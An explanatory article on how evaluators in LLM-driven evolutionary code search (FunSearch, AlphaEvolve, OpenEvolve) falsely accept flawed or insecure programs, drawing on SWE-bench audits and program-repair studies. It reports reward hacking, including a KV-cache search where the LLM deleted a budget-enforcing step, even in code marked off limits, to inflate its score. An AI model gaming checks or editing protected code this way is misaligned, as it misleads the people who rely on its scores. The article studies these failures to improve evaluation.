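# Do fitness evaluators catch the flaws of LLM-generated code? Correctness, security and the gap between score and soundness

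## How evolutionary code generation scores its programs

In evolutionary code generation, a large language model (LLM) writes many variants of a program, an automatic procedure runs and scores each one, and the LLM uses the high scorers to write the next variants. The method grew out of genetic programming, in which researchers had to hand-design the rules for altering a program. An LLM trained on large amounts of human code makes those rules unnecessary.

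*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves one short Python function at a time and found new constructions in combinatorics. Google DeepMind's successor to it, AlphaEvolve, rewrites whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports its use on open mathematical problems and on Google's own infrastructure, where one evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Open-source frameworks such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve have since followed the same design, and Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*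 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes the payments company Klarna, whose search went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks, so many that they have to be judged mostly by score.

### The loop

The user begins with a seed program, which may be very crude. In the cap set problem, one of those FunSearch worked on, the goal is to find as many points as possible in an n-dimensional grid, with three values per coordinate, such that no three lie on a line. The user's code contains a fixed skeleton that repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that does not break this rule. Only the function that assigns priorities evolves, and its seed version gives every point the same priority.

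The next step is variation. FunSearch takes two earlier versions of the function from its database, sorts them by score, labels them version 0 and version 1, and prompts the LLM to complete version 2. AlphaEvolve's prompt includes a parent program, other programs as inspiration, their scores, and any background the user adds. The LLM outputs a list of edits, each pairing a passage of the old code with its replacement, and the edits apply only within blocks the user has marked as editable. Some newer systems replace this single LLM call with a coding agent that reads files, runs the code and debugs it before submitting anything. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) built one such system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*. An *agent harness* is the set of prompts, tools and control code around an LLM that makes it work as a coding agent.

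The evaluator then runs the new program and scores it. For cap sets, it runs the program for several values of n and combines the sizes of the sets found into one score, such as their mean. FunSearch discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or returns invalid output, and stores the rest with their scores. Evaluating one AlphaEvolve candidate can take up to 100 hours of computing, so the system offers a cascade in which a candidate moves on to harder tests that need more computing only if it did well enough on the easier ones.

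Parent selection closes the loop. FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every test input into a cluster, and picks cluster i with probability

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T),

where s_i is the cluster's score and T is a "temperature" that sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. A cluster that scores higher than another by exactly T is about 2.7 times as likely to supply a parent. T falls as the number of stored programs grows, which makes the choice greedier, and periodically jumps back up. Within the chosen cluster FunSearch favours shorter programs.

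A single population tends to converge on the first program that scores well, so both systems keep several populations on separate "islands". In FunSearch, each island starts from the seed and evolves on its own. Every four hours, the system discards the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the best program of a randomly chosen surviving island. AlphaEvolve combines islands with an idea from the MAP-Elites algorithm, which keeps the best program of each of many kinds instead of a single overall best. The cycle repeats thousands of times in AlphaEvolve and about a million times in FunSearch. Even so, only four of 140 FunSearch runs found the record cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, so for such problems the user repeats the whole search and keeps the best result.

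### The parts of an evaluator

The *evaluator*, or fitness function, automatically runs a candidate program and returns the score that the search uses to select programs. In both systems the user supplies the evaluator, and in Google's cloud service the customer also runs it. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* explains that AlphaEvolve proposes programs and receives scores, and that it cannot handle problems that need a person to judge each solution. An evaluator has four parts, though a short one may combine several of them in a few lines of code.

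The *test inputs* are the cases on which the candidate runs, and there are always finitely many. *Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, a standard guide to software engineering, defines testing as checking a program on a finite set of cases selected from a usually infinite domain.

The *oracle* is the part of a test that decides whether an output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, treats it as a function that accepts or rejects observed behaviour, but may give no verdict on some behaviour. The difficulty is establishing the right answer. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, use the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Run on 1900, it returns "false", and the oracle can approve that answer only if there is some basis for concluding that 1900 was not a leap year. That basis may be a written specification, a separate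 program for the same task, an earlier version, criteria supplied by a person, or what an LLM learned in training. Some of these are much easier to defend than others if someone challenges the verdict.

A common way to check a modified program is to compare its output with the original's, as AlphaEvolve did with FlashAttention, a routine at the core of many LLMs. Its evaluator ran each modified version and the original on the same randomized inputs. This comparison can judge any input without anyone working out the answer by hand, but it treats the original's errors as correct. Random inputs also leave most cases untested. At the end, human experts confirmed that the final version, whose central routine ran 32% faster, was correct for all possible inputs.

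A *validity check* is a condition that a candidate must satisfy before its score counts. For example, the program may have to compile, finish within a minute, or use only permitted libraries. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends passing every candidate through three gates. The evaluator first inspects the code without running its core logic, and a failure there brings an enormous penalty, such as minus one trillion. It then runs functional tests in an isolated environment. It measures what the user wants to improve, such as speed or memory use, only at the third gate.

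That last measurement gives the *number to be maximized*. In the simplest mathematical cases, computing it is almost trivial. When the task is to find the largest graph with some property, the evaluator runs the program, checks that the graph has the property, and returns the graph's size. In other cases, the user has to combine several numbers into one. If the goal is to win matches in a tournament, many candidates will tie on wins, so Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* suggests adding the share of available points, multiplied by a weight below one, to the number of wins. An extra win then always raises the score more than any number of extra points. With a larger weight, the search may favor programs that collect points at the expense of wins.

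Google's advice differs on how the oracle's verdicts should enter this number. Its guidance on optimization targets recommends making correctness a hard gate, so that a wrong candidate gets a failing score however fast it is. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, so that a program passing four tests out of five scores 0.8 and stays in the running, because an all-or-nothing verdict gives the search no direction. Both approaches have merit, but combining them carelessly can favor incorrect programs. Suppose the score is the share of tests passed minus the running time in seconds. A correct program that takes half a second scores 0.5, while one that fails a fifth of the tests but takes a tenth of a second scores 0.7. A user can get the benefits of both approaches by letting partly correct programs serve as parents while ensuring that speed never compensates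 for a failed test.

### Accepted programs and sound programs

Suppose a user wants a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the search produces this one:

```
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The program is meant to return the largest number in a list. On [3, 1, 2], [7] and [4, 9, 9, 2] it returns 3, 7 and 9, all correct, and it will pass every test that consists of positive numbers. On [-5, -2, -8] it returns 0, which is not in the list, because the running maximum starts at zero and no negative number exceeds it. Starting from the first element of the list would fix this.

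A *sound program* is one that meets all the user's requirements, including security, on every input it may receive and not only on those tested. Write X for the set of all those inputs and T for the finite set of test inputs. The set of accepted programs, A, contains every program that satisfies the validity checks and whose output the oracle approves on each input in T. The set of sound programs, S, contains every program that meets every requirement on each input in X. A *false acceptance* occurs when the evaluator passes, or scores highly, a program that is not sound. With a strict pass mark, the false acceptances are the programs in A that lie outside S, and the function above is one of them. (Some sound programs may also lie outside A, if the oracle wrongly rejects them. That wastes good candidates but puts no faulty program into use.)

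A better oracle would not have helped here. Even the ideal oracle that Barr and colleagues call the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer, would have approved all three outputs, because they were right. A hundred random tests would probably miss the fault too. If each test list holds ten whole numbers drawn evenly from -100 to 100, all ten are negative in only about one list in 1,076, so a hundred such tests have roughly a 9% chance of exposing the fault. Other false acceptances occur even with good test inputs, because the oracle approves a wrong output or because no part of the evaluator checks the requirement in question. Users often cannot list their requirements in advance. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), subject experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints that they had not known to state.

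The search cannot itself distinguish the faulty function from the repaired one. If the tests used only positive numbers, the two would score identically and FunSearch would put them in the same cluster. It would then favour the faulty function as a parent because it favours shorter programs, and "best = 0" is shorter than "best = xs[0]".

How much a program's flaws matter depends on what the user wants from the search. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve in two modes. In "search mode" the evolved program only has to find one good object, such as a dense packing of circles. If the evaluator checks that object properly, the program's quality hardly matters, and nobody needs to run it again. In "generalizer mode" the program has to work for every size n, but the evaluator tries only some sizes, so the rest need a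 formal proof. Ordinary software resembles the second case because people will run it on inputs that did not exist when the search ended.

A few more terms help describe how A and S diverge during a search. An *evaluator exploit*, often called reward hacking, is a program that raises its score through a gap in the evaluator without doing the task better. The function above would be an exploit if it stored the three test lists with their answers and returned zero for everything else. Georgiev and colleagues found programs that exploited "leaky" verifiers. *Overfitting* is improvement on the cases used for selection that does not carry over to other cases. It can occur without any trick, because a program may suit the test inputs better than other inputs. A *held-out test* is a test that neither the code-writing model nor the selection step sees during the search, and it can reveal both problems.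 When AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for splitting up large matrix multiplications, Novikov and colleagues collected realistic matrix shapes from users, gave half of them to the search and kept the other half to check whether the rule worked in general.

### Security as part of soundness

The repaired function could sit behind a web page where visitors type in their numbers. Suppose the program converts the typed text into a list with Python's built-in "eval", which executes any expression it receives. The program then gives the right answer for every list of numbers, including lists with negatives, but a visitor can also make the server delete files by typing a command to do so.

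Like the earlier program, this one is unsound because it breaks a requirement on some input in X. With an ordinary error, the harm depends on how often the bad input turns up, so a service that receives one all-negative list a year will give one wrong answer a year. But an attacker looks for the bad input on purpose and can send it as often as they like, so its rarity in normal use is little protection. Tests drawn from normal use are also a poor guide, since a generator of number lists will never produce a command.

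An oracle that compares only returned values may also miss the damage. Barr and colleagues count anything a tester can detect about a run as observable, including database state and running time. Security requirements often concern these properties, such as which files the program reads or whether its running time reveals a password. Google's implementation guidance places security reviews in the first tier of tests, before the program runs. But checking only whether a candidate is safe to execute in an isolated test environment does not establish that it is safe to expose to untrusted users.

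Researchers therefore measure correctness and security separately. The *functional pass rate* is the share of programs that pass the tests of intended behaviour. The *secure pass rate* is the share that pass both those tests and the security tests, so it cannot exceed the functional pass rate on the same set of programs. If 80 out of 100 programs pass the functional tests and 50 of those also pass the security tests, the rates are 80% and 50%, and an evaluator that runs only functional tests would accept 30 programs that fail the security tests.

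## Errors that the test inputs miss

Suppose a program gives wrong answers on a fraction e of the inputs it may receive. It passes one randomly drawn test with probability 1 − e, and n independent tests with probability

(1 − e)^n.

A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests. To catch such a program 95% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 tests, or roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. The function that returns 0 for all-negative lists fails on one random list in 1,076, so an evaluator would need more than 3,200 random lists to catch it as reliably.

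The chance that a passing program is wrong depends on what else the search produces. Suppose that of 1,000 candidates, 200 fail on 1% of inputs, 50 are right, and the other 750 fail so often that none of them passes 100 tests. About 73 of the 200 would pass, along with all 50 right ones, so 73 of the 123 passing programs, or about 59%, would be wrong. On a harder problem, with the same 200 faulty programs but only 10 right ones, 88% of the passing programs would be wrong. Running 500 tests instead of 100 would cut the share in the first case to about 3%. But it would catch few errors that are a hundred times rarer, since 95% of programs that fail on 0.01% of inputs pass 500 tests.

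The calculation assumes that the tests are independent draws from the inputs the program will receive in use, that every faulty candidate has the same error rate, that the oracle is always right, and that nobody has used the tests to choose the candidates. Real evaluators break these assumptions, often in ways that allow more faulty programs to pass. If half the faulty programs fail on 0.1% of inputs and half on 1.9%, the average error rate is still 1%, but about 53% of them pass 100 tests, because nearly all of the first half pass. A hundred tests that are slight variations on ten cases may catch little more than ten tests would, and 90% of programs with a 1% error rate pass ten tests. A search also reuses its tests on every new candidate, so faulty programs that pass by luck accumulate.

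Programmers help the evaluator by choosing test inputs where they expect errors, such as an empty list or the largest permitted number, rather than at random. A single list of only negative numbers exposes the faulty maximum function. A few well-chosen tests can catch as many errors as thousands of random ones, so the formula cannot give the rate of false acceptance for any particular evaluator, because it assumes random inputs.

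### Coverage and mutation score

Nobody knows e in advance, so testers use other measures of how thorough their tests are. *Line coverage* is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. *Branch coverage* is the share of the program's decision outcomes, such as the true and false sides of an "if", that occur during the tests. Both can reach 100% while a fault goes undetected. For example, a test on the single list [3, 1, 2] runs every line of the faulty maximum function and both sides of its "if", and the function still returns the right answer.

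*Mutation score* measures how well the tests detect small changes to a program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on all of them. The score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. In the maximum function, changing the starting value from 0 to 1 does not affect the result for the lists [3, 1, 2], [7] and [4, 9, 9, 2]. That mutant passes every test, which shows the tester that none of them checks the starting value. The mutant with ">=" in place of ">" also passes, but no test could detect it because it always returns the same number as the original.

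Researchers have disagreed about how well these measures predict fault detection. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) describes two favourable early studies. Wong and colleagues found that fault detection tracked coverage more closely than it tracked the number of tests, and Andrews and colleagues judged coverage a sensible measure of test effectiveness. Studies also differ on which kind of coverage is best. According to *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025), Gligoric and colleagues found branch coverage among the best predictors of mutation score, while Gopinath and colleagues preferred statement coverage.

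Larger test sets tend to have higher coverage and find more faults, so size may explain much of the apparent relation between coverage and fault detection. Inozemtseva and colleagues found that the correlation between coverage and mutation score largely disappeared when they compared sets with equal numbers of tests. Papadakis and colleagues found much the same for the correlation between mutation score and detection of real bugs.

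Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, revisited both results. They had 11 LLMs write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs, and counted a bug as detected if at least one test passed on the repaired method and failed on the buggy one. When the LLMs saw the repaired method, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also detected more bugs, as did those with higher mutation scores. Both correlations were 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. But among sets of tests by the same LLM, the correlation between coverage and bugs found was typically below 0.2. These measures could therefore help someone choose an LLM to write tests, but would hardly help them choose between two sets of tests by the same LLM.

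When the LLMs saw the buggy method instead, coverage was a poor predictor of whether their tests detected the bug in every comparison. One reason is that an LLM may mistake the bug for the intended behaviour. One LLM was shown a method that wrongly treated two equal texts as different, and it wrote a test that passed only if the method gave that wrong result. Mutation testing does not apply here because it starts from tests that the program passes, and the program fails the tests that expose its bug.

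Coverage is also less useful when it is already near its maximum. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports line coverage close to 100% for most test suites, and a correlation of only 0.11 between coverage and mutation score. Suites with more tests had somewhat lower mutation scores.

Evolutionary search resembles the buggy-code case, since any candidate may be faulty. The user usually writes the tests beforehand, so the tests do not copy a candidate's mistakes. But coverage still cannot show that a candidate is missing necessary code. If a program lacks code for negative numbers, a coverage tool has no such line to report as untested.

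### Early evidence from program repair

The problem first became prominent in automated program repair, where a tool looks for a *patch*, a change to a buggy program that makes it pass all its tests. GenProg, an early repair system, used an evolutionary search over variants of the program, guided by some tests that the program already passed and some that exposed the bug.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Qi and colleagues (2015) re-ran archived patches of this kind. Some patches passed the tests but broke the program's functions, and others did not produce the results the tests were meant to require. Some test scripts checked only a weak proxy for the correct output. For bugs in the PHP interpreter, the patched interpreter was itself used in deciding whether the tests passed.

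Smith and colleagues (2015) used one set of tests to guide program repair and a separate, independently written set to evaluate the patches. Patches made with stronger guiding tests did better on the independent tests, but the study covered only small programs, so the size of this benefit for other programs is uncertain. Reducing each patch to its smallest working form did not eliminate overfitting to the guiding tests. Patches by novice human programmers also overfitted, so automated search cannot be the only cause.

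Long and Rinard later examined the patches that two other repair tools, SPR and Prophet, could generate, and found that wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. The tools found fewer correct repairs when they could consider more kinds of patch, because they tended to stop at an early patch that passed. As in the calculation above, the share of wrong programs among those that pass depends on how many of the candidates are correct to begin with. Yang and colleagues collected 1,988 test-passing patches from a further tool, PraPR, only 83 of which were labeled correct. The other 1,905, or 96%, had overfitted.

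EvalPlus (2023) examined whether tests also miss errors in code written by LLMs. It expanded HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions that many developers used to compare models, to about 80 times as many tests. An LLM supplied the first inputs, an automatic procedure varied them, and a filter removed those that the task did not allow. A reference solution for each task supplied the expected outputs. Many programs that had passed the original tests failed the expanded set. The method suits these small functions because they depend on little besides their arguments. A change to a large software project may also depend on files, settings and other parts of the code.

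### Re-testing accepted patches

Most of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of tasks from real open-source projects. An AI agent receives a project's code and a written report of a problem, called an issue, and submits a patch. The patch counts if it passes hidden tests from the original human fix. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that passed human screening.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches that 30 leading agents had submitted by the end of 2025 and that had passed the original tests. They used an LLM to strengthen those tests. The LLM first wrote tests for code that the human fix affected but the existing tests did not run. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to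 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

One task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, but the only password in the original test was already text. Twenty-five patches passed without converting the password to text, although they would fail on a password stored as a number. Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches by hand and found that 47 contained wrong logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

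The LLM's first new tests exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 tasks. Adding tests for the lines they had not covered raised this only to 198, while the tests aimed at deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. Running the relevant code was seldom enough to expose a wrong patch, and the bigger gain came from checking what the code did.

The number of wrong patches an audit finds depends heavily on how thorough it is. On the same 11,041 patches, the tests added by an earlier project, UTBoost, rejected only 105. A low count from one audit is therefore weak evidence that few wrong patches remain. *UTBoost* (2025) also found an error that new test inputs could not have fixed. The program that reads SWE-bench's test logs had been missing results, and for this reason alone 79 wrong patches had counted as passes on SWE-bench Verified.

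The 20% figure may be somewhat too high. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the human fix, and they repaired those tests before counting. Excluding those tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%. Similar requirements that they missed in other tests could account for more of the rejections.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of the developers' existing tests on 877 accepted patches from three systems, including the test files that SWE-bench had skipped because the human fix left them unchanged. These tests showed that 68 of the patches, or 8%, were wrong. The study then looked for inputs on which a patch and the human fix behaved differently and found them for 260 patches, 215 of which had passed all the developer tests. Such a difference is not always an error. The study examined 77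 of the patches that behaved differently by hand and found that 22 were wrong and four were correct. The other 51 remained uncertain because the issue did not specify what should happen.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found a higher rate in patches that a much smaller, nine-billion-parameter model wrote for SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training agents. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two LLMs called it incorrect and a script confirmed that it changed behaviour that the original code and the human fix shared. By this rule, 26% of 1,854 passing patches were wrong, and another 37% remained undetermined. The rate was substantial for both easy and hard tasks. The confirmation is fallible, though, since two of the researchers each reviewed 15 patches from the "wrong" group and agreed with the verdict on only ten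 and twelve, respectively.

The developers' own tests suggest that at least 8% of accepted AI-written patches should have been rejected. Estimates that rely partly on LLMs range from 15% to 26%. Newer agents may do better or worse. By September 2026 the leading system scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified, but these re-tests do not cover its patches.

### Maintainers and competitors as judges

Maintainers judge a patch on more than whether it passes the tests. The evaluation group METR recruited four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their judgments. The adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of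 the human-written patches that the projects had actually merged. After the adjustment, the agents' average score was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests.

Wrong programs account for only part of this gap. Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others were just verbose or ignored the project's style. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to revise their work after comments. Experts can also disagree about correctness alone. Wu and colleagues report that when five professional developers judged each of 189 repair patches, all five agreed on only 118.

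Competitors on the programming contest website Codeforces have an incentive to find errors in each other's accepted programs. They can challenge a program by submitting an input on which it should fail, and they gain points if it does and lose points if it doesn't. In *Codehacks*, Hort and Moonen counted about a million challenges, of which 393,382 succeeded. Their dataset contains 288,617 of the successful inputs, covering 5,578 problems. Most successful challenges made the program give a wrong answer, and most of the rest made it exceed its time limit.

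People, not LLMs, wrote these programs. The 39% success rate is not the share of accepted programs that are wrong, because competitors challenged only those they suspected. Hort and Moonen also describe a less selective check, which ran 541,552 accepted programs from AtCoder, another competition site, on random inputs. It found at least one wrong program for 43% of the 939 problems. The share of wrong programs may be far smaller, because a single wrong program is enough for a problem to count.

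In *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an LLM agent acts as the challenger. It reads a program, runs experiments on it and writes inputs meant to break it, while a trusted solution supplies the right answers. For programs that use hashing, which reduces long data to short numbers, the agent constructs two different inputs that hash to the same number, which a random generator would almost never produce. To find targets, Shi and colleagues compared the verdicts of an existing dataset's tests with the true labels, which disagreed on about 6,000 programs.

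### Beyond Passing Tests

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, October 2026) reviews 628 studies of techniques for making LLM-written code more readable, efficient or secure. Only 70 measured any quality besides the one they were trying to improve. Studies did not report whether the code still worked correctly for nearly three in ten of the reported improvements, and correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower for about a quarter.

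Kadam then ran ten of the techniques on four models. In one technique, an automatic analyzer lists a program's style or structure faults, and the LLM revises the program until there are fewer. Each revision had to pass a set of public tests, but on one model the share of programs that passed the hidden tests of the enlarged HumanEval fell by almost ten percentage points. The two models from Google's Gemma family also did worse on the hidden tests as the procedure chose the best-ranked program from more attempts.

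These losses did not recur on programming contests held after the models' training ended, where no technique changed correctness by more than chance could explain. Kadam therefore attributes much of the loss to HumanEval itself. Models have probably seen its solutions in training, and the strongest ones score so close to the maximum that they have little room to improve. The result still shows that a program can become less correct while passing the visible tests at each revision, but it does not show how often this happens on new problems.

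### What carries over to evolved programs

Most of this evidence concerns code that did not come from evolutionary search. The SWE-bench patches came from agents that submitted one answer per task, and people wrote most of the competition programs. Only the program-repair studies examined searches that used test results to select among many variants, and those searches did not use LLMs.

The measured rates therefore do not transfer to a system such as AlphaEvolve. Its candidates have a different mix of errors, and it may try thousands of them against the same tests, so rare flaws have many more chances to get through. But some of its evaluators are much stronger than SWE-bench's. A program that checks a circle packing exactly does not depend on a few examples from a human fix, and a comparison with a trusted original can use as many random inputs as the budget allows.

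The explanation does transfer. Tests written to confirm one solution are often poor at rejecting wrong solutions that differ from it, and an evolutionary search produces many solutions that the test writer did not anticipate.

### Tests that reject correct programs

An evaluator can also make the opposite error and reject a sound program. In one SWE-bench task, described in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), a Django date field crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The hidden test requires the repaired field to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test that loads a helper function by a name that does not appear in the issue, so a program that works without that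 helper fails.

Aggarwal and Hu asked two LLMs to judge whether each task's tests required something that the issue didn't specify. Both found such requirements in 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. The researchers then had an LLM loosen those requirements in the Verified tests and re-ran 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% now passed. Some of these patches may still be wrong, because looser tests also accept more incorrect code. When the LLM was told to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed.

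Zhang and colleagues required firmer proof, counting a test as too strict only if it rejected an actual alternative fix that an LLM judged to reflect a reasonable reading of the issue. In SWE-Gym, 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks they judged (55%) had such a test. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken, with overly strict tests among the main causes. It also withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

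Other checks found that tests rarely reject valid patches. In METR's study, maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), one agent plants a bug and writes a hidden test for it, and another tries to repair it. Two of the researchers examined 50 failed repairs and found that 45 had missed the bug, while three were valid.

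These results conflict less than they seem to. A task can have an overly strict test even when most of the programs that fail it are wrong, so counting the affected tasks gives a larger number than counting the programs wrongly failed. Task difficulty also matters. Zhang and colleagues found overly strict tests on 74% of the tasks their model never solved and on 20% of those it sometimes solved. As agents improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so defective tests account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

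The 97% score on SWE-bench Verified is surprising given these findings. A system with that score fails 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must solve at least 102 of the 117 that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged. It may have guessed the unstated details or inferred them from the surrounding code, but it may also have seen the human fixes in training. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 because of such contamination.

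In a search, wrongful rejections waste good candidates and also raise the share of wrong programs among those that pass. Suppose that in the example of 1,000 candidates the tests also reject half of the 50 correct programs, while the number of wrong programs that pass stays the same. The passing group then has 73 wrong programs and 25 correct ones, and the share of wrong ones rises from 59% to about 75%. Adding tests that every program must pass can only shrink the accepted group, which may become more or less reliable depending on which programs the new tests remove.

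Zhang and colleagues compared how false rejections and false acceptances affect an agent trained on test results. Training mostly on tasks without overly strict tests raised the agent's score on two other benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points. New tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches made no detectable difference. This does not show that false acceptances are harmless, since three quarters of them remained. Errors that have little effect on an agent learning from thousands of test results may also still matter to a user who keeps a single winning program.

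## Requirements that the evaluator does not check

Adding test inputs helps only if a faulty program fails on some of them. Suppose the function that returns the largest number in a list must also leave the list unchanged, because other code relies on its order. A version that sorts the list and returns the last element always gives the right number but changes the order. If the oracle compares only the returned number, this version never fails, so e in the formula (1 − e)^n is zero and the program passes however large n is. To catch the fault, the evaluator must also check that each run leaves the list unchanged, and then a single unsorted list is enough.

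### A memory policy that kept everything

When an LLM processes a prompt, it stores numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the key-value (KV) cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. For long prompts, the cache can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy determines which tokens to drop from the cache to save memory.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for such policies. Each candidate had one function that rated the importance of tokens and another that returned the positions of the tokens to keep. The evaluator applied the policy and then scored the model on the RULER benchmark, which tests whether a model can find and use information in a long prompt.

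In one set of experiments, the researchers launched four runs of 500 iterations each. The best programs from two of the runs were supposed to discard 88% of the cache, and they scored 95.6 on the full benchmark. The same model scored 95.7 with nothing discarded. The researchers found this suspiciously close, so they checked which tokens the two programs had kept and found that both had kept every token. The LLM had deleted the short piece of code that cut the ranked list of tokens to the permitted number, so the function returned every position. The evaluator kept whatever was on the list and never compared its length with the budget.

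Testing on more benchmark questions would not have revealed that the two programs left the cache intact. The search scored candidates on a small sample of RULER, but the two programs also scored almost the same as the uncompressed model on the full benchmark, because a model with its whole cache does well on any question.

Poudel and colleagues changed the evaluator to require the right number of positions, with no duplicates and none outside the prompt. A program that breaks any of these rules now counts as invalid, whatever its benchmark score. They also restored the missing step in both programs. One then scored 68.2, about as well as several existing policies, and the other scored 27.0, below all five existing policies in the comparison. The faulty evaluator had given both programs the same score, although one ranked tokens reasonably well and the other badly.

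The same failure recurred in a longer run of 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1,073 the best program was valid and scored 90.7 in the search's own tests. By iteration 1,264 a program that kept every token had replaced it with a score of 95.6. This time the deleted step was in code that the researchers had marked as off limits, but OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers. Either restricting what the LLM may edit or checking the length of the list would have prevented this.

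Checking for an exact token count would wrongly reject policies that keep or drop tokens in blocks of 20. For example, discarding 88% of a 4,096-token prompt leaves a budget of 491, which is not a multiple of 20. For these policies, the researchers let the block-selection code determine the count. This avoids wrongful rejections but relies on that code being correct. An upper limit of the budget plus 19 tokens would allow rounding up to a whole block and still reject a policy that kept every token.

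### Scores that stand for the wrong quantity

A program can pass every validity check and still earn its score for something the user does not want. The best policy that Poudel and colleagues report is an example. They designed most of it themselves, and evolution only adjusted its weights. At 88% compression it scored 84.6 on RULER, twice the 42.2 of the existing policy ExpectedAttention. But on multiple-choice questions about long books, the model answered only 10% correctly with the new policy, compared with 36% with ExpectedAttention and 40% with its full cache. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, but they found the same pattern on a second long-document benchmark, where ExpectedAttention retained 92% of the uncompressed score and the new policy 65%. Their explanation is that the new policy concentrates on recent parts of the prompt, which works for finding the facts that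 RULER hides in its texts but loses early passages needed to follow a long document.

Finite tests can also mislead when the user wants to know about a limit. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for sets of numbers that have both few distinct sums and few distinct products, and wanted to know how these counts grow as the sets become very large. The evaluator could only test particular sizes, and at those sizes AlphaEvolve found sets slightly better than the best known growth rate would suggest. The evaluator measured these sets correctly, but the researchers analysed the construction and concluded that its advantage came from the modest size of the sets and would vanish in the limit.

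Stating a requirement in the prompt does not ensure that the final program meets it, because the prompt can influence what the LLM writes, but only the evaluator determines which programs survive. Another of their problems is to place rectangular tiles on an n-by-n grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. The prompt asked for a method that works for every n, but the evaluator tried only perfect squares such as 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares, and the one that the researchers tested on other sizes did well on some and poorly on others. More test inputs would have helped in this case.

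The score may also depend on something incidental to the idea being assessed. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) evolved programs for cosmology, including one that reconstructs the early state of the universe from its later state. A new algorithm often contains adjustable numbers, such as the scale over which to smooth a map. The LLM has to guess their values, so a good algorithm can score below a worse one because of a bad guess. MadEvolve therefore tunes these numbers before it computes the score. The simplest version tries a few values for each new parameter and then keeps the best one fixed. The three applications in the paper use a more powerful method that follows the gradient of the score.

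Tuning makes the comparison between algorithms fairer, but it also gives each candidate more chances to fit the few simulations used to score it. Li and colleagues try to limit this by looking for algorithms with as few free parameters as possible, since such algorithms usually generalize better.

The choice of measure matters even when every parameter is well tuned. A natural way to score a reconstructed map is to average its correlation with the true map over several scales. Correlation does not change if every value in the map doubles, so a map with the right pattern but the wrong strength scores as well as a correct one. The average can also hide a loss at one scale. If one program has a correlation of 0.9 on large scales and 0.5 on small ones, and another has 0.8 and 0.7, the search will select the second because its average is higher (0.75 against 0.70), even if the user cares mostly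 about large scales. Simulating more universes would make both averages more precise but would not change which program wins.

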